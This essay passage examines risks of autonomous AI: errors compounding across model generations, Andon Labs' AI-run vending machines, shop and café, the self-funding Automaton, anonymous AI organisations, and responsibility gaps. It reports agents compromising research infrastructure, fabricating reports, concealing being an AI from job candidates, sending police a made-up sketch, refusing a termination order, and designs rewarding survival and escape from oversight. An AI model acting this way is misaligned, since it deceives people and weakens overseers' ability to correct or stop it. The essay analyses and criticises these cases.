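Here c is the share of the existing error that people and tests remove, r is the factor by which the next generation multiplies what remains, and u is the new error that each generation adds. Suppose r is 1.2, so each generation increases the error it inherits by a fifth. If checks remove half the existing error each generation, the total error levels off at 2.5 times u. If they remove only 10%, it reaches about 14 times u after ten generations and keeps growing.

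Nobody has measured these quantities, and a model's aims do not reduce to a single number. But the calculation shows that without step 4, the error could stay small even if every generation made new mistakes.

There is some evidence for step 4. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as quoted by Zinner, that it "may lose visibility" into processes that people could then find difficult to understand and control. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the sessions where colleagues used to help them fix experiments. Agents may simply be answering their questions better, but people also learned how the systems worked in those sessions.

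The evidence that a flaw would grow from one generation to the next is much weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which shows that agents in a research setting can do serious things that nobody wanted. But human correction still worked. People shut down the service that the company used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release.

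Stopping one project does not necessarily slow the whole effort. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. Computing for the affected experiments on that class of model fell by 59% the following week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

### Whether measurement would catch the error

Defenders of automated research can reply that results are measurable, so people don't need to understand every step. This argument works well for some tasks. Before each release, Anthropic asks its model to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Anyone can time the code and see whether the checks pass. In May 2025 its model averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 another had reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours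 to reach fourfold.

Good scores may not reveal an error in a model's aims, because a model that cares too much about scoring well may score very well. METR's estimate of faster progress also applies to well-specified tasks, and good results on those do not establish that a model will behave as intended elsewhere. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that even capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Good measurements can justify letting an agent work on a training file unsupervised, but not yet letting it decide what a successor should value.

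### Whether choosing the questions is enough

OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release systems. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

The current division of work between researchers and models may not last. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which knew how each session had turned out, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and one from April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. Models have improved on this test, but the results give no reason to replace researchers who are choosing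 well.

Much of the objection would also still apply if people kept the choice of research questions. A research director who picks the right question can still get a wrong answer, and will need to understand the work or trust someone who does. If the only available reviewers are agents with the same flaw as the agents that did the work, the director's authority will not help much.

### Whether faster research makes AI safer

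The most hopeful reply is that agents could also speed up the research that makes AI safe. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety problem, which was how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success as the share of a gap that they closed:

share closed = (result − weak model alone) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model alone)

Two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong one in about a week. The agents, which proposed and designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong one 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

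This result is impressive, and the problem matters directly to the objection because better supervision would raise the share of errors that checks remove. The contest was uneven, since 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a week. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models the size Anthropic releases, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Agents that speed up safety research also speed up work on more capable models, so speed alone does not determine whether the world becomes safer. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but accepts that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. The balance could favour safety if laboratories gave safety work a larger share of their computing power, or waited for its results before training the next model. People would have to make both decisions while competitors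 were moving faster.

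## Businesses and self-funding agents run without people

An agent that runs a business deals with customers, suppliers, employees and officials, many of whom never chose to work with software, whereas an agent that writes code or runs experiments mostly affects the company that uses it. Andon Labs, which advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" on Y Combinator, has put agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café. The Automaton, an agent that Sigil Wen announced in February 2026, is also meant to fund itself, without money from an owner.

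### Seven vending machines

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business for a year. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, the company mainly wanted to know when AI systems would be able to acquire money by themselves. A supervised agent with the right aims could make goods cheaper, but one with other aims could use its earnings to pursue them. Early models were far from doing either, and one version of Claude tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

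By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could send them special requests through Slack. The company's *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

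In the report's most expensive example, a customer found nothing to buy and asked for credit to use later. The agent was holding a "happy hour" with everything priced at $1, and it offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so the business received nothing and owed $49,000 worth of goods.

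At a customer's request, the agent had been scoring each customer's "trust" and "business" in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to those scores than to profit. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone eventually questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion.

These were unusually difficult customers. At most sites, people tried to trick the agent several times a day. Some copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase. The agents would probably have done better with ordinary customers, though any business open to the public will attract a few people who try to trick it.

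Newer models did much better, and by the end of 2025 the best ones could run a vending machine at a profit, technews reports. People could still manipulate them. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked one machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In 2026 staff at *Fortune* tried to trick Vendo, another of the company's agents, with a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but it refused. When dozens of requests arrived at once, however, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, according to Lichtenberg.

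### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and staff. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, had $21,000 to open a café. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

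Neither business has made a profit. By September the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. At that rate, about $8,000 a month, the rest would last less than eight months, and the lease had well over two years left. The café took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setting up.

The café's novelty also seems to have worn off. In the spring it drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day, according to an AFP report in Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November most days brought fewer than 10 purchases, and that on many of those days running Mona's model cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $15 each, ten purchases would bring in $150, which would probably not cover one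 barista's wages for the day plus rent and ingredients.

Both agents handled one-off jobs such as hiring a painter or getting a permit fairly well. They were worse at jobs that depended on remembering what they had already done. According to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and the baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who works on the project, blamed some of this on the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that text, the model can no longer take it into account.

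Andon Labs expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve. This is believable because the vending machines made no meaningful profit at first but became profitable within months. However, a vending machine has no staff to pay and hardly any rent, and while a better memory would stop Mona from buying gloves, it wouldn't bring in customers.

### What people still do

Lukas Petersson's phrase for these businesses is that they have no human "decision-makers". People have still done a good deal of the work, including some of the deciding:

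| Business | What the agent decided | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Vending machines, 2025 | Stock, prices and suppliers | Restocked the machines, paid refunds, reviewed emails, made the final purchases and reminded agents about profit |
| Shop, 2026 | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours and hiring | Signed the lease, employed the staff, served customers and reviewed a dismissal |
| Café, 2026 | Suppliers, orders, hiring and pay | Prepared the food, pointed out bad orders and stood ready to overrule the pay |

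The dismissal, in August 2026, was the shop's first. The agent, Luna, had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action. Staff at Andon Labs noticed the problem and asked it to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

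Accounts conflict on how much Luna decides on an ordinary day. Luna's post *On Running a Real Business*, from the shop's second week, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input and the rest taken to "the Board". Someone online had asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI's, but the post offered examples instead, such as orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules. Five months later, SFGate's reporter wrote that people had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", but also called Luna a "decent manager".

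An agent's own description is weak evidence of how much it does without people. Two of Andon Labs' vending agents had invented a pricing team, with names, and a safety inspection report. The clerk's view is also partial, because the clerk sees the shop floor but not Luna's emails to suppliers. Andon Labs could settle the question by publishing the log, including every correction that staff made.

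The company's practice is easier to defend than its slogan. In its 2025 report, it planned to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand tricks like the fake Slack profile. This policy is compatible with eventually having no humans in the loop, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety from humans in the loop is "a mirage", because a human in the loop stopped the MacBook orders. The automated monitoring also had gaps. To save money, the company gave the monitoring models only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often could not tell whether an agent's claims were true.

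Removing people from only part of a process also caused trouble. Staff processed refunds by hand, and when they were slow to respond one day, the agent acting as chief executive began describing a "nuclear" payment crisis in capital letters and created many meaningless notes and tasks. The agent was authorized to run the business but not to issue refunds, and nobody had given it a sensible way to wait for staff.

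### Letting businesses fail while they are small

Andon Labs deploys its agents to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Businesses run by AI are coming, whether or not Andon Labs builds any.
2. Real customers and employees bring out problems that a simulation misses.
3. Mistakes in a small business that people are watching do little damage.
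4. It is therefore better to find the problems now than after such businesses have spread.

The founders said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they were not trying to build a worldwide chain of AI-run shops. In a blog post quoted by RetailWire, they said the prospect of AIs employing people seemed "a bit dystopian".

The second premise has good support. The fake Slack profile revealed that agents could see only a user's name, so they could not tell apart two people with the same name. Hiring raised an ethical problem that a simulated vending machine could hardly have produced. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

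The third premise is weaker, because Andon Labs does not bear all the damage. A barista at the café told AFP that the salary was good but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked staff to pay for purchases themselves. Hanna Petersson said that examining such issues was part of the experiment and that the company would have stepped in if the pay had been bad. The baristas at least know they work for an experiment. Mona also sent the Swedish police a permit application with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, and officials had to deal with it. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a digest of Willison's post, treats this as more serious than the eggs, since neither the police nor the suppliers had agreed to take part.

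Having a person check what an agent sends to outsiders would reduce the work it creates for the police, but it would also put a human back in the loop. Someone made such a check when a vending agent tried to write to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The number of businesses run this way also matters to the argument. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, a bank account and a browser, so that other people can hand a business over to it. The company wants to see many more experiments than it could run itself. It accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. If Pion succeeds, though, there will be too many businesses for Andon Labs' staff to step in at each one as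 they did with Luna.

The protection for employees may not last either. Andon Labs guarantees the shop workers' pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. But it added "For now", and blooloop quotes its prediction that such guarantees "will be intractable" once people can no longer stay in the loop. The experiment therefore tests working for an AI with guaranteed pay, a condition that the company expects to disappear.

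### How the Automaton works

Luna and Mona can lose money for months because Andon Labs covers the losses. Wen announced the Automaton as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, explains that most of its parts already existed. Agents already had wallets, a system for automatic payments online, and a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to look for work. Wen combined them under the rule that an agent unable to pay its way must stop:

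1. The heartbeat wakes the agent.
2. The agent checks its tasks and the balance in its wallet.
3. It does whatever work it has found, and pays for the computing it uses.
4. If the balance is running low, it cuts back.
5. If the balance reaches zero, the loop stops.

Whenever an agent spends more than it earns, the time it has left is

days left = balance ÷ (daily costs − daily income)

An agent with $100 in its wallet, costs of $8 a day and income of $3 a day runs out of money in 20 days. Mona would do badly under this rule, because on many days the café's revenue does not cover the model's fees, let alone the rent.

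To keep itself running, the agent has to buy computing power without a person opening an account or approving the purchase. Wen's company, Conway, set up a marketplace for this called Conway Cloud. It rents out servers and access to models for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, and requires no registration or proof of identity. A few days after the launch, Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could do this at meaningful scale.

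Copying makes an agent's earnings matter more, because a copy also needs a server and money. An agent that earns more than it spends could pay for a second agent, which could pay for a third. To test Wen's announcement, an outsider would need to know how many agents had covered their own costs, for how long, from what kind of work, and whether any had paid for a copy. A wallet with money in it is not enough evidence, since the money may have come from the person who started the agent or from speculators curious about the project.

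### The feedback-distance objection

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder who doubted that the Automaton was really autonomous, had a more basic objection. His post, which ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces, begins "Bro, this is wrong", and goes on to say that it is bad for the world to lengthen the "feedback distance between humans and AIs". The post is short and leaves some steps unstated. With those filled in, the argument is:

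1. AI systems do what people want largely because people see what they do and correct them.
2. An agent that earns its own money and needs no one's permission can go on for longer before anyone sees or corrects what it does.
3. The longer it goes uncorrected, the further it can drift from what people want.
4. With today's agents the result is mostly "slop", meaning worthless output in place of solutions to people's problems.
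5. With much more powerful agents, the result could be a disaster for humanity that nobody can reverse.
6. Developers should therefore not lengthen the distance.

An owner who pays an agent's bills gets crude feedback every month, because a large bill for nothing useful is a reason to check what the agent has been doing. Under the Automaton's design, the owner pays nothing and so may have no reason to check at all.

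Wen could challenge the second premise. An agent that sells something gets feedback from its customers immediately, perhaps sooner than a company's agent gets it from a busy manager. But customers respond only to what they buy. If an agent sells cheap advertising by flooding strangers with messages, the distance is shorter for the advertiser, who is satisfied and comes back, but longer for the strangers, who have no way to correct the agent.

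Keeping people close to an agent is also not enough to ensure that its mistakes are corrected. Mona's baristas worked in the café every day and told it that they could not cook the eggs, yet bad orders kept arriving, partly because Mona forgot earlier ones. With Luna, the late arrivals went on for months although it had an attendance policy and supervisors who could read its records. In both cases someone could have corrected the agent quickly, but either nobody did or the correction did not last. For Buterin's argument to hold, people must also notice mistakes, and agents must remember what people tell them.

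These cases do not support the Automaton. If agents go wrong for months with a safety company looking after them, agents that nobody looks after will probably go wrong for longer. The fifth premise is much harder to test, because watching an agent sell small services cannot tell us what a far more capable one would do. Buterin distinguished between today's agents, which waste effort, and future ones, which might be dangerous. His argument is a modest reason to object to the Automaton as it was in February 2026 and a much stronger reason not to make its design standard.

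Buterin also based an objection on Ethereum's purpose. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes him as writing, "The point of ethereum is to set us free." On this view, people built the technology to reduce other people's control over them, and freeing software from human control doesn't serve that purpose. Someone who doesn't share the purpose can ignore this objection and still accept the rest of his argument.

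### Survival as a stand-in for usefulness

Christopher separately objects that the Automaton is designed to survive, not to complete any task. This would be a problem even if people watched the agent constantly. If an owner read every message within an hour of the Automaton sending it, the feedback distance would be short, but the agent would still need money more than it needed to be useful. Conversely, a charity could set up an agent to translate medical leaflets, pay its bills for ten years and never look at the results. That agent would have a useful goal and no need to earn, but the feedback distance would be very long.

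Customers' payments may be some evidence that an agent is useful, but fraud also brings in money, and plenty of useful work, such as fixing free software, earns nothing. An agent that had to cover its costs would therefore have a reason to commit fraud and to avoid unpaid work. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, which worries Christopher because existing models have already gone to some lengths to prevent their own shutdown.

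When a member of *Fortune*'s staff told Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a person, it refused. This is not clear evidence of a survival motive, because a vending agent could not keep operating if any customer could shut it down. But refusing the same instruction from an owner would be a serious fault, and an agent built to survive would have more reason to refuse.

Stopping an agent when its money runs out limits waste, and Andon Labs' vending agents might have given away less if they had given more weight to avoiding bankruptcy. But the rule is a poor safety measure, because it shuts down incompetent agents that harm nobody and lets an agent keep running if it has found a profitable way to cheat people.

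Copying makes this worse. Suppose 90 agents do useful work and earn enough to double their number every three months, while another 10 run scams and double every month and a half. After a year, if nobody interferes and each copy does the same work as its parent, there are 90 × 2⁴ = 1,440 useful agents and 10 × 2⁸ = 2,560 scammers. The scammers' share has risen from 10% to 64%, although no agent has changed its behaviour or been told to cheat. These growth rates are invented, and in practice victims and the police would interfere. But under this arrangement the agents that earn the most are copied the most, and the person who wrote the original instructions has no further say in which ones spread.

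The same objective has appeared outside cryptocurrency. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* describes a start-up that creates a company from a single prompt, with an agent that "maximizes revenues while trying to avoid bankruptcy with no human intervention". Andon Labs gave Luna a similar objective, to make a profit, but the company's staff could overrule a profitable decision that treated an employee badly.

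### A written constitution and other replies

Wen's design includes a constitution, a written set of rules for the agent, which can partly answer the objection about survival. If the rules clearly require the agent to shut down rather than deceive or harm anyone, survival is no longer its highest goal, at least on paper. A constitution can do little about feedback distance, because written rules don't help anyone find out whether the agent follows them.

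A model may also fail to apply rules that it has and could follow. Luna wrote a reasonable attendance policy, lost track of it, and applied it only when people told it to look. An Automaton running for months would have to consult its constitution without a reminder, even when its wallet was almost empty and a dishonest job would refill it.

The Automaton is also an open-source template, so anyone can copy the code and change it. Even if the published constitution is strict, a careless or dishonest developer can delete it before starting an agent. Wen also claims that the agents improve themselves. If an agent can change its own code, something outside its control has to stop it from changing the rules, and every copy needs the same protection.

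Nader Dabit, a software executive, defended the project on other grounds. According to Christopher, he argued that experimentation is the spirit of cryptocurrency, and that most of the people who moved the field forward did so by releasing something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. This is a good reason to allow experiments, but it does not show that they must be run on the open internet with real money. Christopher would like to see more projects like the Automaton, tested in controlled settings. Despite its slogans, Andon Labs is closer to that than Wen is, because it knows where its agents are, can stop them, and publishes many of their failures.

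### Owners who cannot be found

An organisation that seems to run itself could also be useful to people who want to avoid blame. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) imagines a trading business made up of AI agents. It buys large stakes in a dozen companies within a morning, then illegally uses inside information from them to trade ahead of others. Its human owners have hidden their identities behind a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single party controls. When the authorities try to intervene, they have no one to question, and confidence in the regulator has already suffered.

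Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, argues that most regulation rests on three assumptions:

- regulators can identify whoever makes the decisions
- they can hold those people to account and make them obey the law
- the activity takes place within some country's jurisdiction

An anonymous organisation run by agents on servers in several countries could defeat all of them. Anonymous owners and shell companies did this long before AI, but they usually needed some people to do the work, and investigators could find and question those people. If agents did the work, investigators would have no such witnesses. Agents also give a known owner a new excuse, that the software made the decision and nobody told it to. Whether a court should accept that excuse is a question of responsibility, separate from the problem of identifying the owner.

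The Automaton is a much better example of this danger than Andon Labs. It can buy computing from Conway Cloud without anyone giving a name, so a person could start one, have it send its profits to an anonymous wallet, and never appear in any record of what it did. Andon Labs is a poor example because it signed the shop's lease and legally employs the staff, so a worker with a complaint about Luna knows whom to sue.

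Benedict proposes that any autonomous organisation that holds assets or trades should keep records that the public can audit, and that regulators should have a "kill switch" for cases such as transactions that threaten to destabilise a market. Regulators could test these rules in controlled trials before applying them widely. The proposals would work best on organisations whose owners want to operate legally. An owner trying to hide from regulators would not install the switch, so regulators would need to act through companies the agent depends on, such as those that rent it servers or run its model.

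The Automaton's dependence on a few such companies, which Buterin criticizes, is therefore also a safeguard. If an Automaton starts defrauding people, Conway Cloud can refuse to rent it a server and the model's developer can refuse its requests, even if nobody learns who started it. An agent that ran its own model on computers spread among anonymous hosts would be more autonomous in Buterin's sense and much harder to stop.

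## Who is responsible when no person was involved

The owner of an Automaton can hide, so its victims may never learn whom to blame. A harder problem arises when a system does harm and investigators find everyone who had anything to do with it, but it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes such gaps from cases where the responsible person is never found. Someone who steps in chewing gum on a pavement may never learn who dropped it, but whoever did deserves a reprimand.

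Suppose a public hospital buys access-control software from a company whose agents write and test all the code, as StrongDM's do. One module suspends any account that seems to log in from two places at once, because this often means someone has stolen a password. One night the hospital switches to a backup network, and the module locks every nurse out of the medication records for 40 minutes. A nurse working from memory gives a patient a second dose of a drug, which causes permanent kidney damage. Nobody at the company had read the module or written a scenario in which a hospital changes networks.

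### Makers who cannot predict their machines

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its owner. The maker explains in the manual what the machine will do, so the owner can decide how to use it. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

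A machine that learns from use outgrows its manual. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to the movements of the people who work there, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. The argument goes:

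1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns while it works will do things that its maker and its operator can neither predict nor control.
3. It would therefore be unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
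5. Morality and law therefore need some way to deal with harm for which nobody is responsible.

The second premise fits some agents much better than others. Matthias worried about techniques in which a computer writes the program, because they put machine-generated code between programmers and their product. The hospital's faulty module is ordinary code, even though a software factory sounds like what Matthias described. An engineer could have read the module and found the rule about two logins, whereas nobody can directly read the contents of a neural network. The company didn't know about the rule because it had a policy against inspecting the code.

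Matthias also counts cases in which expert supervision is impossible for economic reasons, but this is a weaker excuse. A garage that skips brake inspections to save money is still to blame when the brakes fail, unless inspections would have found almost nothing.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the first premise with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure but is still responsible, because they knew a seizure was possible and decided to drive. According to the chapter, people are responsible if they helped to cause the outcome, made their own decision, and knew or should have known the risk. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without a proper warning.

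The chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility where nobody could have foreseen the harm. It does not count a self-driving car that hits a cyclist as such a case, because the car's owner knows, or should know, that accidents like this can happen. An agent that runs a business can go wrong in many more ways. Andon Labs could foresee that Mona, the agent in charge of its café, would make mistakes with officials, but could hardly have foreseen that Mona would send the police a made-up sketch of a street. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends on how precisely the owner must have foreseen it, because every harm is foreseeable as "some mistake" but almost none is foreseeable in detail.

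A reasonable standard in between is whether a careful person would have guarded against that general type of harm. Locking staff out in an emergency is one of the most obvious ways access-control software can hurt someone, so the company should have tested for it, even if no one had thought of backup networks.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues:

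1. A war can be just only if there is someone whom it is fair to hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it learned to make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
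5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The step about the officer is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for existing "autonomous" weapons, as they are for artillery shells that may land off target. His argument applies only to weapons that really choose for themselves, and he admits that what this involves "must remain somewhat mysterious". Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the step, arguing that commanders can have the necessary control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm.

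Both sides use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to children who are independent enough to escape an officer's control but too immature to be responsible themselves. On his view, blaming the officer would mean blaming someone for acts they did not control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concludes instead that the officer who armed the child is responsible for the civilians the child kills. The chapter's reading is more convincing because giving a weapon to someone you cannot control is part of what the officer did wrong, so the lack of control does not excuse the officer.

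The premise about just wars can also be disputed. Leveringhaus points out that in one tradition of moral philosophy, the permission to kill depends mainly on whether the target has become liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. On that view, a killing is not wrong just because no person is responsible for it. Whether people are entitled to have a human decide whether they are killed is a separate question about dignity.

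Sparrow's premise has even less force outside war. People accept that a hospital may use a lift even if some possible breakdowns would be nobody's fault. Matthias describes how society already uses taxes or insurance to spread the cost of some blameless losses, such as when a remotely controlled Mars rover falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. So even if agents create responsibility gaps, a further argument would be needed to show that nobody should use them.

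### Different kinds of responsibility for one failure

"Who is responsible?" can be a request for someone to blame, for an explanation, for money or for a promise that it will not happen again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that much of the debate has dealt with only one of these at a time. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, any of which can be missing:

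| Kind | What it means |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of what a person intended, knew or controlled |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's actions and reasons to other people |
| Public accountability | Explaining official conduct to a public body that can question and judge it |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and to promote goals that society shares |

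They treat legal liability, which includes the duty to pay compensation, separately.

**Culpability.** In the hospital case, everyone has an excuse. The engineers followed the company's method. The executive who banned code review can point to a high satisfaction score, the share of test runs that would probably have pleased a user. The hospital's IT manager relied on the supplier, the developer of the AI model had never heard of the hospital, and the nurse could not open the records. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations created this "problem of many hands" long before AI.

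When many people contribute to a disaster, some of them can still be to blame. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after a crew member left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the designers had provided no warning lights. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that several people were responsible and that the difficulty was working out each person's share. The hospital case looks similar. The executive knew that nobody would read the code and that a lockout could endanger patients. The executive deserves much of the blame if the company did no emergency testing, but perhaps nobody is to blame if it tested thoroughly and missed one strange combination of events.

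**Moral accountability.** The patient's family will want to know why this happened. The company can probably explain what the module did, since an engineer or another agent can read it afterwards. It will have more trouble justifying the rule's use in a hospital, because nobody considered whether it was safe there.

**Public accountability.** The hospital must answer to health officials, but the important decisions were made inside a private company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors who could not or would not explain errors in software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Even an honest supplier may be little help. According to Stanford Law School's article on StrongDM, no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, and auditors have no method for judging software that agents tested against copies of real services.

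**Active responsibility.** Somebody has to make sure that it does not happen again. Adding a scenario about backup networks would fix this fault, but somebody also needs to ask which other emergencies the tests leave out. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that prevention does not require punishment, because a technician can repair the system. That is true of a known fault, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to look for faults that have not yet hurt anyone.

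### Whether the decision to deploy is enough

Leveringhaus objects that the idea of a responsibility gap lets the people who deploy an unpredictable system "off the hook far too easily". They know that it may do something unexpected, and they impose that risk on others. Johnson and Noorman agree that if a gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to use systems without knowing how they would behave, and decided not to set rules about who answers for them. They cite the view that an agent's owner should take responsibility for everything the agent might do, which would not require the owner to approve each action.

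Hindriks and Veluwenkamp conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either no one is to blame for the harm, or designers, developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame because they failed to keep the risk at a morally acceptable level. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap, partly because responsibility takes several forms.

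These arguments work well against the claim that nobody is responsible for anything an agent does. But they establish responsibility for taking a risk, which is not quite the same as responsibility for the injury. Suppose ten companies skip the same emergency tests and only one company's agent injures a patient. If the fault lies in taking the risk, all ten are equally to blame, and the patient's family has no special complaint against the company that supplied their hospital. Most people would think the family does have one. The same puzzle arises when only one of several drunk drivers hits someone, so it is not unique to agents.

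The arguments also depend on someone deciding which risks are acceptable. Simpson and Müller (2016), discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, compare AI systems to bridges. A bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame if its builders took every reasonable precaution and kept the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care for AI, and that engineers who set the standard themselves may honestly conclude that they are blameless. For a similar reason, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. Meeting a satisfaction threshold is weak evidence of care if the software company chose the threshold itself.

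Other sceptics accept that responsibility gaps exist but ask why they matter. Königs (2022) challenges pessimists on this point in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This shows at most that "gap" is the wrong word for something harmless. The better reply to Königs is that victims may go without compensation or an explanation, and companies may take less care. How much a gap matters therefore depends on whether other arrangements can compensate victims, give them an explanation and keep companies careful.

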